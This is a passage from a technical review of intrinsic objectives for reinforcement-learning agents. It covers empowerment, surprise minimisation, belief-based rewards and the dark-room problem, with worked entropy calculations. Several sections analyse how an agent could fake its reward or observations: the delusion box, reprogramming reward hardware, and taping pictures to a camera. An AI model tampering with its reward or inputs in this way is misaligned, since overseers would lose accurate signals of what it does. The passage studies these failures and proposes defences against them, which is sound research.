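Ji and colleagues first tested SEE on simulated robots, with five seeds for each task. A four-legged robot in a closed arena walked to the middle, where it had the most room to move, then used its skills to move in different directions. When they measured empowerment over the position of a ball instead, the robot went to the ball and kicked it in different directions. A robot gripper moved behind a group of blocks and used its skills to knock them about.

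The larger test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, which is a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent sees only part of the map and has 17 actions, including collecting materials, making tools, fighting and eating. Its networks have a memory of earlier steps, which is empty at the start of each skill. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. A high estimate of empowerment doesn't guarantee interesting behaviour, so they also counted how many of the game's 22 achievements the agent unlocked. These include collecting wood, making a pickaxe and defeating a zombie. The agent received no reward for any of them.

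SEE agents consistently unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode across five seeds, each tested in 128 random worlds. Ji and colleagues cite about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method, from a 2026 paper by Mohamed, Ji, Eysenbach and Berseth. The gap is substantial, but the comparison may not be quite even. Ji and colleagues say both methods trained for a billion environment steps, but they list two billion steps per seed in their settings for SEE. That figure also excludes nearly as many steps again, which SEE used to train its classifier. SEE's count covers both parts of each episode, so some of the achievements come from randomly drawn skills rather than from the potential policy.

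The kinds of achievement fit the predictions about empowerment fairly well. In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Skills that started from that point then made a pickaxe, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy. Early in training, the agent also surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house to defend itself against enemies. They show a selected episode of this from one seed. They also show selected episodes from the other four seeds in which agents altered the landscape, but they don't say how often this happened.

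SEE agents also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons, which a simpler objective could have taught them. Ji and colleagues trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, and it also learned to survive. But it didn't learn the more complex crafting, because its reward measured only whether it stayed alive.

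## The case for objectives over an inferred state

An agent whose score depends on its observations can raise that score by changing the world, or by changing only what reaches its sensors, as the robot at the blank wall does. In 2011, theorists of general-purpose agents were discussing this problem and a possible solution, in which the agent infers the state of the world from its observations and its score depends on that inferred state. In 2021, Rhinehart and colleagues built an intrinsic objective on the same principle.

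### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program, which the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. The program can leave the observation alone, alter part of it or replace it entirely. The box stands for any way an agent might control its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

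Ring and Orseau's paper compares four idealised agents. Like AIXI, a theoretical agent, they consider every possible environment that fits their experience, weigh each by its prior probability and choose the action with the highest expected score. No computer could run AIXI, but such agents are useful for working out what a perfect optimiser of a given score would do.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The agent may do this even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Suppose the box exists with probability p, and the agent could earn an average reward of r without it. Using the box is worth more than p, and not using it is worth less than pr + (1 − p), so the agent will use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. A goal-seeking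 agent, whose goal is a particular series of observations, will also use the box if that is quicker than producing them in reality.

The prediction-seeking agent is the closest of the four to a surprise minimiser. It scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes mistakes while learning about its environment, and each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. If it initially gave the true environment a probability of 1/1,024, it can expect to make about ten mistakes. It needs fewer to discover that there is a delusion box, because many possible environments contain one. Once it thinks a box is more likely than not, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and makes no more mistakes.

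The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it looks for observations that it can't predict. It won't use the box consistently, because it would learn nothing from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it has no reason to bring order to its surroundings. In the busy room, it would do better to leave a particle loose than to stop it, because a loose particle keeps supplying new information.

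These arguments are informal, and the paper presents few of them as proofs. The argument about prediction is still worrying for surprise minimisation. A reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still observe everything else, but an agent that seeks predictable observations has to fake the observations themselves, so it can no longer see its environment. A robot that can't reprogram its camera can get much the same result by pointing the camera at a wall.

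### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looks for a solution in how people avoid deluding themselves. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident they were in the kitchen and, because he couldn't hear them, believed they were resting and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs' actual well-being, so he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are. He can still watch a film, because he knows the events in it aren't real.

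Hibbard proposes that an agent should compute its utility in two steps. It first takes its history of actions and observations, h, and finds the program q₀ that best explains it:

q₀ = the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce this history, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that halves with each extra bit in the program's length. The program has internal states that the agent can't observe. The agent then averages its utility over the possible histories of those states, z:

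u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

If the utility is 1 when the dogs are content and 0 when they aren't, and the model's probability that they are content is 0.9, the agent's utility is 0.9 whether or not it can see them.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples contains a delusion box. A hidden variable is either true or false. It keeps its value for three steps out of every four and takes a random value on the fourth. The agent normally observes the variable, but it can switch on an override and see a value it chooses. Its utility is 1 whenever it has correctly guessed the variable one step ahead. With the override off, it can guess correctly on three steps and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If it leaves the override on, it loses track of the variable and the average falls to 0.5. An agent whose utility depended on the observation could score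 1 at every step by choosing what to see and then guessing it.

For this to work, the agent has to learn that the variable and the observation are different things, which it can do by experiment. When it switches the override on for a step or two and then off again, the observation returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value. Hibbard therefore gives the agent a training phase, in which a separate utility function rewards it for learning about its environment. The agent switches to its permanent utility function once its model predicts well enough.

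Hibbard gives a general reason why such agents keep observing the world. They need observations to estimate the hidden state, and more accurate estimates can earn them more utility. He notes an exception for deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so its utility function places no extra value on further observation. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

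A more practical difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer can only supply specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and hope that they later match something in the model. They may match nothing, or they may match the wrong thing if the model is inaccurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, but regards this as a simpler failure than self-delusion.

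*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines Hibbard's proposal under the name "belief-based rewards". In its example, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but can also tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Because the agent has a clear view at first and can remove the pictures later, a model that predicts its future observations has to track where the real diamonds are. A reward based on that model's beliefs can therefore encourage the agent to collect real diamonds.

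The paper attaches two conditions. The beliefs must contain the relevant information, which they can't if no observation ever reveals it. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another might list the states in the opposite order and write (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched a model between these representations, an unchanged reward function would start to reward the opposite behaviour.

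### What to compute from a belief

An intrinsic objective can't use Hibbard's specifications, because nobody tells the agent which objects matter. It can instead use the entropy of the agent's belief. Entropy doesn't depend on what the states are called, so the beliefs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The belief therefore doesn't need to be interpreted, but the objective can still distinguish the hospital trolley from the dust only by how uncertain the agent is about each.

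Agents that act on beliefs can still have opposite objectives. Zamboni and colleagues train such agents to maximise state visitation entropy, which means visiting as many states as evenly as possible. Rhinehart and colleagues aim to minimise this entropy because they want an agent to control its environment rather than cover it.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares three objectives for agents with the same kind of belief. The agents live on a grid of 25 cells with a food source in each of two opposite corners. An agent loses a unit of energy at each step and must stand at a source to tell whether it contains food. An agent that maximised the variety of its future actions moved between the two sources, while agents that used active inference or empowerment mostly stayed near one. Since all the agents updated their beliefs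 in the same way, the difference must come from what their objectives rewarded.

### The goat and the fence

Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate their choice of objective with an agent outdoors among trees, changing weather and a goat. While the agent chops down a tree, the goat wanders out of view, and the agent becomes uncertain where it is. What the agent does next depends on its incentive:

- **A predictable view.** If the agent minimises the entropy of its next observation, it looks for a place where plants, animals and weather vary as little as possible. It can succeed by avoiding the goat.
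- **A certain belief.** If it minimises the entropy of its belief, it has to find the goat and keep track of it. But it doesn't mind changes that it can predict.
- **An unchanging world.** If it minimises the entropy of its latent visitation, meaning the distribution of inferred states over the whole episode, it also has a reason to keep the goat in one place. It finds the goat, builds a fence around it, and builds a house to keep out the weather.

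The fence is useful because it lets the agent look away without losing track of the goat. Rhinehart and colleagues speculate that agents that are good at preventing change will generally learn more complex behaviour than agents with the other two incentives.

They also draw an analogy with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being in physics that controls a door between two compartments of gas. The demon watches the molecules and opens the door at the right moments to gather them on one side, and the gas can then do work as it expands. The researchers expect their agent to gain control over its environment in a similar way, by using information to reduce disorder. They acknowledge that the analogy is informal.

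The analogy does help explain their objection to objectives based on observations. Friston argues mathematically that predictable sensations imply predictable hidden states, but his argument assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between the two. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for any agent that can't perceive what is outside its view, such as the one in the dark room.

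### How IC2 infers the state

The method is called IC2, for Intrinsic Control via Information Capture. It uses a latent state-space model made up of neural networks, which does three things:

- It predicts the next latent state, z, from the present one and the agent's action. This prediction is p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- It corrects the prediction using the latest image. The result is the agent's belief, qₜ(z).
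- It reconstructs the image from the latent state.

These steps of prediction and correction do the same job as Bayes' rule, but the model has to learn them. The latent state has 16 variables with 16 possible values each and no preset meanings. The model can improve its predictions by remembering a goat that has left the picture, because the goat may come back into view.

Training makes the reconstructions more accurate and penalises large corrections. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

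KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) ÷ p(z)]

This is the extra surprise from expecting p when the true distribution is q. It is zero when p and q are the same. In the first section's example, where the model favoured one of four equally likely outcomes, it is 2.19 − 2 = 0.19 bits.

IC2 also keeps a running average of the agent's beliefs since the start of the episode:

q̄ₜ(z) = the average of q(z) over all steps up to t

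The average shows both uncertainty and change. If the agent always knows the colour of the alternating lamp, each belief has an entropy of zero, but the averaged belief has the lamp's visitation entropy of 1 bit. The general relation is

H(q̄) = average of H(q) + average of KL(q ‖ q̄)

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the agent is at a typical step. The second measures how much its beliefs change during the episode. The total can be zero only if the agent is certain of the state and the state stays the same.

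### Why the agent needs a second policy

None of this works if the agent's model doesn't include the things that move. If the agent has never encountered the particle in the busy room, its model can't represent uncertainty about the particle's position, and an agent in the dark room would appear to have everything under control. Rhinehart and colleagues make the same point about the demon, which would have no incentive to gather molecules that it didn't know existed.

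Random exploration may sometimes be enough to find moving objects, but IC2 trains a separate exploration policy to look for them. The policy's reward is high where the model has more to learn. IC2 estimates this with seven versions of the part of the model that predicts the next latent state, measuring how much they differ in the probability they assign to the state that the agent then infers. Once all seven versions have learned that the particle is equally likely to jump to any of the four cells, their predictions match even though the particle still moves randomly, so the exploration policy is no longer rewarded for watching it.

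Training repeats the following steps:

1. The exploration policy and the control policy each run for 20 episodes.
2. IC2 adds both sets of episodes to its stored data and uses the data to train the latent state-space model.
3. It improves the exploration policy using the disagreement reward.
4. It improves the control policy using a reward based on the agent's beliefs.

The control policy learns only from its own episodes. It benefits from the exploration policy indirectly, through a model that represents more of the environment. Both policies take the current belief as input, so they can respond to things no longer in view.

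### Four rewards based on beliefs

Rhinehart and colleagues define several rewards for the control policy and compare them in experiments with camera images. In the formulas below, E is an average over latent states drawn from the current belief qₜ, unless stated otherwise.

The **certainty** reward is minus the entropy of the belief:

−H(qₜ) = E[log qₜ(z)]

An objective over an inferred state encourages the agent to learn about its environment and to avoid or prevent unpredictable changes. It gives the agent no reason to seek or avoid predictable ones.

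**State information gain** measures how much the latest observation changed what the agent expected:

KL(qₜ(z) ‖ p(z | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)), averaged over the previous belief about zₜ₋₁

A reward for gaining information encourages the agent to make informative observations. But Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent could gain information without becoming more certain, by causing chaos that it only partly understands. It would learn more than if it had stood still, but end up less certain. This reward also differs from the exploration reward, which concerns what the model has yet to learn about how the environment works in general.

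The **niche creation** reward is minus the surprise of the current belief, as measured against the average belief so far:

E[log q̄ₜ(z)]

This reward is high when the agent is confident that the environment is in a state that has been common during the episode. It is like SMiRL's reward, but with inferred states in place of observed ones. Rhinehart and colleagues include it to reduce the number of states the agent believes it visits and to make the agent more certain.

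The **IC2** reward is minus the divergence of the current belief from the average:

−KL(qₜ ‖ q̄ₜ) = E[log q̄ₜ(z) − log qₜ(z)]

The IC2 reward equals the niche creation reward plus the entropy of the current belief. It encourages the agent to bring its beliefs closer to the average, but gives it a bonus for being uncertain. Rhinehart and colleagues added the bonus to encourage exploration, which might lead the agent to a broader niche. The bonus works against the certainty that the averaged belief is supposed to promote, so an argument for minimising the entropy of the averaged belief does not automatically support the IC2 reward.

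### Scoring the two rooms

We can compare four measures exactly in the simplified two-room environment. The table gives each in bits per step over the long run of a single episode. These are our own calculations, not results from Rhinehart and colleagues' experiments.

| Measure | Aim | Hide | Watch | Intervene | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation entropy | Minimise | 0 | 2 | 0 | Hide or intervene |
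| Belief entropy | Minimise | 2 | 0 | 0 | Watch or intervene |
| State information gain | Maximise | 0 | 2 | 0 | Watch |
| Entropy of the averaged belief | Minimise | 2 | 2 | 0 | Intervene |

An agent that hides always sees a blank, so the entropy of its next observation is zero. An agent that watches sees the particle in one of four equally likely cells, so the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After an agent intervenes, it sees the particle in the same cell every time, so the entropy is also zero.

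The hiding agent gives each cell a probability of 1/4, so its belief has an entropy of 2 bits. The other two agents can see the particle and are certain where it is.

State information gain is positive only for the watching agent. At the start of each step it assigns probability 1/4 to each cell, then it sees where the particle is and gains 2 bits. The hiding agent assigns the same probabilities but learns nothing that changes them. The intervening agent already knows what it will see, so it also gains nothing.

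The entropy of the averaged belief is 2 bits for the hiding agent, because each of its beliefs is spread evenly over the four cells. It is also 2 bits for the watching agent over a long episode. Each of that agent's beliefs is certain, but they point to different cells, so their average is spread evenly. The intervening agent holds the same certain belief at every step after its opening moves. Those moves make up a shrinking share of the average as the episode goes on, so the entropy approaches zero.

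Of these objectives, only minimising the entropy of the averaged belief favours stopping the particle over both hiding from it and watching it. An agent can get observation entropy just as low by hiding, and belief entropy just as low by watching. Maximising state information gain favours watching, because the agent would stop gaining information if it stopped the particle.

The second and third rows differ even though Rhinehart and colleagues describe minimising belief entropy as equivalent to maximising expected information gain. The agent's remaining uncertainty is its uncertainty before the observation minus the information it gains. The two aims are equivalent if the agent's actions can't affect its uncertainty before the observation, but here they can. Watching leaves 2 − 2 = 0 bits and intervening leaves 0 − 0 = 0 bits, so belief entropy gives both the same score, while information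 gain does not.

The advantage of intervening also depends on averaging within a single episode. Because the stopped particle's cell varies between episodes, an average over many episodes would have an entropy of 2 bits for all three policies. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that others could extend their estimate to several episodes with more computation. In this environment, that extension would remove the agent's reason to intervene.

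A small change to the example separates certainty from stability more clearly. Suppose a loose particle moves around the four cells in a fixed order. An agent could look at it once, go to the dark room and know where the particle was at every later step. The agent's observation entropy and belief entropy would both be zero, as they would if it had stopped the particle. The entropy of its averaged belief would still be 2 bits, because the particle would keep visiting all four cells. An agent that minimised this entropy would go back and stop the particle, even though it already knew where the particle would be.

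## Does minimising surprise lead to hiding in a dark room?

A dark, silent room is about as predictable as a place can be, yet people don't choose to spend their lives in one. This is a problem for the theory that living things act to minimise surprise. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Later debate has mostly concerned people and animals, but it matters for robots too, because a reply that works for an animal may depend on something a robot doesn't have.

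Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, direct the objection at predictive processing, a family of theories according to which the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions about its experiences. Defenders can't simply reply that anyone in the room would get hungry and leave, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says he could lie there with his eyes shut and correctly predict that he would get hungrier and then die. Defenders have to explain why minimising prediction error would make him get up.

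*The Problems with Prediction* separates the question of why a surprise minimiser would leave a dark room from the question of how it could come to explore and play. Defenders of surprise minimisation usually answer the first by appealing to the agent's expectations and the second by appealing to the value of information.

### Expectations that make darkness surprising

Surprise is relative to a model. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, distinguish the entropy of an agent's states, H(S), from the agent's long-run surprise under its own model m, H(S | m). The model can include innate expectations, such as not being dehydrated. A dark room then has low entropy but high surprise because, as Friston puts it, "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". Species differ in what they expect, and *Free-energy minimization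 in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

This reply doesn't apply to SMiRL without modification, because SMiRL fits a new model in every episode. If the agent stays in the dark, the model soon assigns darkness a high probability. The reply requires expectations that persist no matter how long the agent stays there.

We can calculate how such expectations would affect the agent's behaviour in the two rooms from the earlier sections. The agent has nine possible observations: a blank, and eight views of the particle, which can be loose or at rest in any of four cells. Suppose a fixed model gives the blank a probability of 1/64 and divides the rest equally among the eight views. Hiding then produces log₂ 64 = 6 bits of surprise per step, while watching the particle or stopping it produces about 3.02 bits, so the agent leaves the dark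 room but has no reason to stop the particle. Suppose instead that the model makes each view of a resting particle eight times as probable as any other observation. Surprise is then about 2.21 bits when the agent sees the particle at rest and 5.21 bits otherwise, so the agent stops the particle.

Whoever wrote the second model has in effect written a reward. For any reward r(o) that depends on the observation, we can set

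p(o) = 2^r(o) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of an observation is then log₂ Z − r(o), so minimising average surprise is the same as maximising average reward. The second model corresponds to a reward of 3 for seeing the particle at rest and 0 for anything else. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, regard it as useful that goals and rewards can be treated as expectations, because the resulting models make detailed predictions about how animals learn from reward.

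Sun and Firestone accept that expectations can explain why an agent leaves the room, but object that they could be used to explain any behaviour. They compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music with nobody there to reward them, Skinner answered that they were reinforcing themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or empty. Sun and Firestone worry that the same is true of the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will. People may not make such predictions, and if theorists can add a prediction to match whatever someone does, the prediction explains nothing.

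They also point out that there are two ways to correct a prediction error. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can go and find water, or she can predict that she won't drink, which may be easier. Evolution may have made some predictions impossible to revise, but that would make it hard to explain why people can fast or go on hunger strike.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that predictions differ in precision, which is roughly how much confidence the agent has in them. They argue that agents start out more confident of good outcomes than the evidence warrants, and that this optimism leads them to act. For example, an animal may keep foraging during a famine because it still expects adequate blood sugar. Some bodily predictions are precise from birth, while others become precise through habit or social learning. In a hunger striker, ideological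 expectations are temporarily more precise than bodily ones. Van de Cruys and colleagues also deny that their theory fits any possible behaviour. Once researchers have specified an organism's body, its niche and the expectations that come with them, the theory should give definite predictions about how the organism will act.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a dark room with a drip and a thermostat, so that it meets every bodily expectation. They doubt that anyone would stay there either. A defender could add optimistic predictions about seeing friends or going on hikes, but these are optimistic only because the person wants those things. An ascetic might be optimistic about a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone conclude that this brings back the desires the theory was supposed to replace. They add that people often try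 to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may ask friends to stop him, whereas a mechanism for fulfilling predictions would lead him to drink more.

In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, Klein (2020) agrees that a theory without desires, drives or reward signals has trouble explaining motivation. He thinks more modest predictive models succeed, though, in areas such as motor control.

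Whether human desires are really predictions matters less to someone building a robot. A robot given fixed expectations will leave the dark room. But the designer has to choose which observations it should expect, and people use intrinsic objectives largely to avoid such choices.

### Learning now to avoid surprise later

Seth and colleagues argue that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period has to be curious in the present. Exploring may surprise it more often at first, but what it learns can help it predict and control what happens later.

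The formal version of this argument uses a quantity called expected free energy. Furutanpey and Dustdar write it as

G(π) = −E[log p(o | C)] − E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[KL(q(θ | o, s, π) ‖ q(θ))]

The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest G. C stands for the agent's preferences, q for its beliefs and θ for the parameters of its model of the environment. The averages are taken over what the agent expects to happen if it follows π.

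- **Preferred outcomes.** The first term is the expected surprise of the agent's observations under its preferences. It is low if the agent expects to observe what it prefers.
- **Information about the state.** The second term is low if the observations will tell the agent a lot about the present state.
- **Information about the rules.** The third term is low if the agent will learn a lot about how its environment works.

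We calculate G for the two rooms by looking one step ahead after the agent's opening moves. The third term is zero because the agent already knows the rules. The second term lowers G by 2 bits for watching and does not change it for the other policies.

| Preferences | Hide | Watch | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine observations equal | 3.17 | 1.17 | 3.17 |
| Blank has probability 1/64, other views equal | 6.00 | 1.02 | 3.02 |
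| Particle at rest eight times as probable as anything else | 5.21 | 3.21 | 2.21 |

With equal preferences, the agent leaves the dark room only to gain information about the state. It then watches the particle without stopping it, as it would if it maximised state information gain alone. The agent stops the particle only if its preference for seeing the particle at rest outweighs the 2 bits of information it gives up by doing so. That requires a preference model in which each view of a resting particle is more than four times as probable as each view of a loose one.

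This reply probably doesn't follow from minimising long-run surprise alone. An agent in a perfectly dark room can already predict with certainty that it will see a blank at every future step, so learning more couldn't reduce its surprise. The agent leaves because expected free energy counts information as a benefit in itself. Seth and colleagues say that the information terms arise naturally from the mathematics and are not an ad hoc addition. Even if they do, that doesn't show that the agent would be less surprised in the long run if it left.

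In an environment that never changes, an agent will eventually have nothing left to learn, so the information terms will also stop influencing what it does. Only its preferences can then give it a reason to go anywhere.

Sun and Firestone also object that Seth and colleagues don't specify how long the long run is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, and almost any behaviour might reduce surprise over one of these. They also doubt that improving predictions is why people reread a favourite poem or why a terminally ill patient takes an exciting trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They describe the free-energy principle as a framework for generating testable models, not as a testable hypothesis itself. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain.

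Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, propose that the paradox arises mainly from a different assumption, that agents should have accurate models of the world. They use an agent-based model built on active inference, the version of the theory in which agents also act to reduce prediction error. Their proposal fits with the idea of optimistic predictions, since an agent that always revises its predictions to match the facts can't use them as targets for action.

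### When predictable observations mean a predictable world

Under the free-energy principle, animals keep their actual states within limits by minimising the surprise of their sensations. This is easiest to justify if states and observations have a smooth one-to-one correspondence. Suppose that the state is a single continuous quantity S, and the agent's sensor gives a reading X = g(S). Then

H(X) = H(S) + E[log₂ |g′(S)|]

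where g′(S) is the sensor's sensitivity, or how far the reading moves for a small change in the state. If the sensitivity is constant, an agent that lowers the entropy of its readings by 1 bit must also have lowered the entropy of the state by 1 bit.

Even if a sensor's readings correspond one-to-one with states of the environment, an agent that can adjust the sensor can reduce the entropy of the readings without reducing that of the environment. Suppose a thermometer's needle moves two centimetres per degree, and the agent resets it to move one. The entropy of the needle's position falls by 1 bit, although the temperature varies as much as before. This helps to explain why Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel had to assume that natural selection has kept animals' senses informative.

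When an agent turns to a blank wall, its reading no longer depends on the state, so g′ is zero and the formula doesn't apply. Its observations can then be perfectly predictable however much the hidden state varies, as in the dark room.

### A game between surprise and control

Some researchers have tried to get agents out of the dark room by also rewarding them for finding surprise. An agent that only seeks surprise can have the opposite problem and stare forever at a screen of random static. The static stays surprising because earlier frames don't help the agent predict the next one.

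Fickinger and colleagues try to avoid both traps with Adversarial Surprise, in which two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward, computed from observations. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of the total that the Control policy earns on its next turn, so it does best by leaving the agent in a situation that is hard to make predictable. Only surprise in the second half of the Control policy's turn counts, so that policy can do something surprising at first if it will make later observations more predictable.

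Fickinger and colleagues prove a result about this game for environments in which no two states can produce the same observation. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

H(O) = E[H(O | S = s)] + H(S)

The first part, the emission entropy, is how unpredictable the observation is when the state is known. A screen of static has high emission entropy. An agent that could divide its time freely between states would maximise H(O) by spending time in each state in proportion to 2^h, where h is that state's emission entropy in bits. With three quiet rooms and one room whose screen shows eight pictures at random, it would spend 8/11 of its time in front of the screen.

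They define a dark room as any state with the lowest emission entropy. They assume that the agent can travel with certainty from every state to some dark room and back, and that the longer of the two journeys takes exactly T steps. If the Control policy always ends its turn in a dark room, emission entropy is the same wherever it ends up. The Explore policy can then raise H(O) only by raising H(S), which means spreading the agent's visits over more states. The theorem shows that the agent will come within T steps of every state, but not that it will make any of those states more stable.

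This definition of a dark room is about noise in the observations and leaves out what the agent can't see. In our two-room example, the state completely determines the observation, so every state has zero emission entropy and counts as a dark room. The theorem wouldn't apply there anyway, because it assumes that no two states share an observation, and eight states in the example produce the same blank observation. That assumption rules out the kind of partial observation that makes hiding possible.

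In the experiments, the agent saw a 5 × 5 window onto a grid with four rooms. Some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. This window probably breaks the theorem's assumption too, since an empty room looks the same whatever is happening next door. Adversarial Surprise visited every room during training, and more rooms per episode than SMiRL, random network distillation (RND) or an earlier method with two competing policies. SMiRL stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall.

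During training, the Control policy first learned to go to a dark room, and the Explore policy learned to go back to the flashing lights. The Control policy then learned to lock the door to keep the Explore policy out. This is an example of long-term planning to reduce surprise, as Fickinger and colleagues say. But the lights keep flashing behind the locked door, so the agent has hidden from them in a more elaborate way without controlling them.

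They also trained agents on four Atari games without showing them the score, using five seeds. Adversarial Surprise scored higher than the four methods they compared it with in three of the games. In the fourth, Freeway, SMiRL did best. Hugessen and colleagues later found that a surprise minimiser scored zero in Freeway, so the result seems to depend on how researchers implement the method.

### Letting the agent choose a direction

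Hugessen and colleagues criticise the adversarial approach for being prone to unstable training. In their own method, S-Adapt, a single policy is rewarded for either minimising or maximising surprise throughout an episode. S-Adapt treats the choice between these rewards as a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to find out which of two slot machines pays more. Before each episode it picks the option with the higher value of

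average payoff so far + √(log t ÷ N)

where t is the number of choices so far and N is the number of times it has picked that option. The second part encourages it to retry options that it has neglected. The payoff is f, the proportional difference in entropy from an agent that acts at random. If a random agent's entropy is 10 bits, a surprise minimiser's is 6 and a surprise maximiser's is 15, the payoffs are 0.4 and 0.5, and S-Adapt will come to prefer maximising.

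Hugessen and colleagues trained the agent for 10 million steps with five seeds per environment. It learned to maximise surprise in the maze, where it found the exit, and to minimise surprise in Tetris. On a 32 × 32 map with butterflies, it minimised surprise and caught more than half of them. But on a 10 × 10 map, and on the large map when the butterflies were very densely packed, it maximised surprise and avoided them. A random agent catches many butterflies in a crowded space, so avoiding them changes the entropy more than catching them does. The payoff measures how much the agent influences entropy, and the behaviour that influences it most may not be what the designer wants.

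S-Adapt doesn't solve the two-room problem either, if the agent measures the entropy of its observations. An agent that acts at random will soon stop the particle by chance, then spend about half its time in each room, which gives an entropy of 1 bit over a long episode. Hiding reduces the entropy to zero, for a payoff of 1. A surprise maximiser could divide its time equally between the blank, the four views of the loose particle and one view of the particle at rest. Its entropy would be log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits and its payoff 1.58. S-Adapt would therefore maximise surprise, and the particle would stay loose for at least two thirds of the episode.

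### One reward for both directions

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching between opposite rewards keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. Their method, PRIME, has a single objective:

U(s, a) = I(θ; S′ | s, a, D) − λ E[H(S′ | s, a, θ)]

The first term is how much the agent expects to learn about θ from the next state S′, given its past data D. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew θ exactly.

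Suppose λ is 0.5, and the agent finds a switch that either always turns a lamp on or always turns it off, with equal probability. Trying the switch teaches the agent 1 bit, so U is 1. Once it knows what the switch does, U falls to 0. With a coin it knows to be fair, the agent has nothing to learn and 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so U is −0.5. The agent will therefore investigate what it can learn about, then prefer what it can predict, so it won't keep watching a screen of static.

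In the two rooms, the result of applying this objective depends on whether S′ is the state or the observation. The agent knows the rules, so only the penalty matters. If S′ is the state, hiding and watching both score −1 because the particle keeps jumping, whereas intervening scores 0. If S′ is the observation, hiding also scores 0. Furutanpey and Dustdar assume that the agent observes the full state, so this second case never arises for their agents.

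They tested PRIME on small versions of the butterfly and maze environments with 15 seeds. The maze column gives the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged across seeds.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement between several models | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
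| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

PRIME did fairly well in both environments, but so did RND, an older method that rewards only novelty. Furutanpey and Dustdar didn't compare PRIME with S-Adapt. The way PRIME defines a situation also gave it some help with the butterflies. PRIME estimates what the agent has left to learn by counting how often the agent has been in each situation, and the number of remaining butterflies is part of the definition. Catching a butterfly therefore puts the agent in a less familiar situation, which earns it more reward.

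By the end of training, PRIME's success rate in the maze had fallen to 0.04, and the other intrinsic methods had declined too. The agent trained on the task reward kept reaching the exit in 14 of 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar's theory predicts the intrinsic methods' decline, because an agent that has learned everything about a maze gets no further reward for exploring it. They suggest saving the agent at its peak and training it on a task from there.

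### Where the preferences come from

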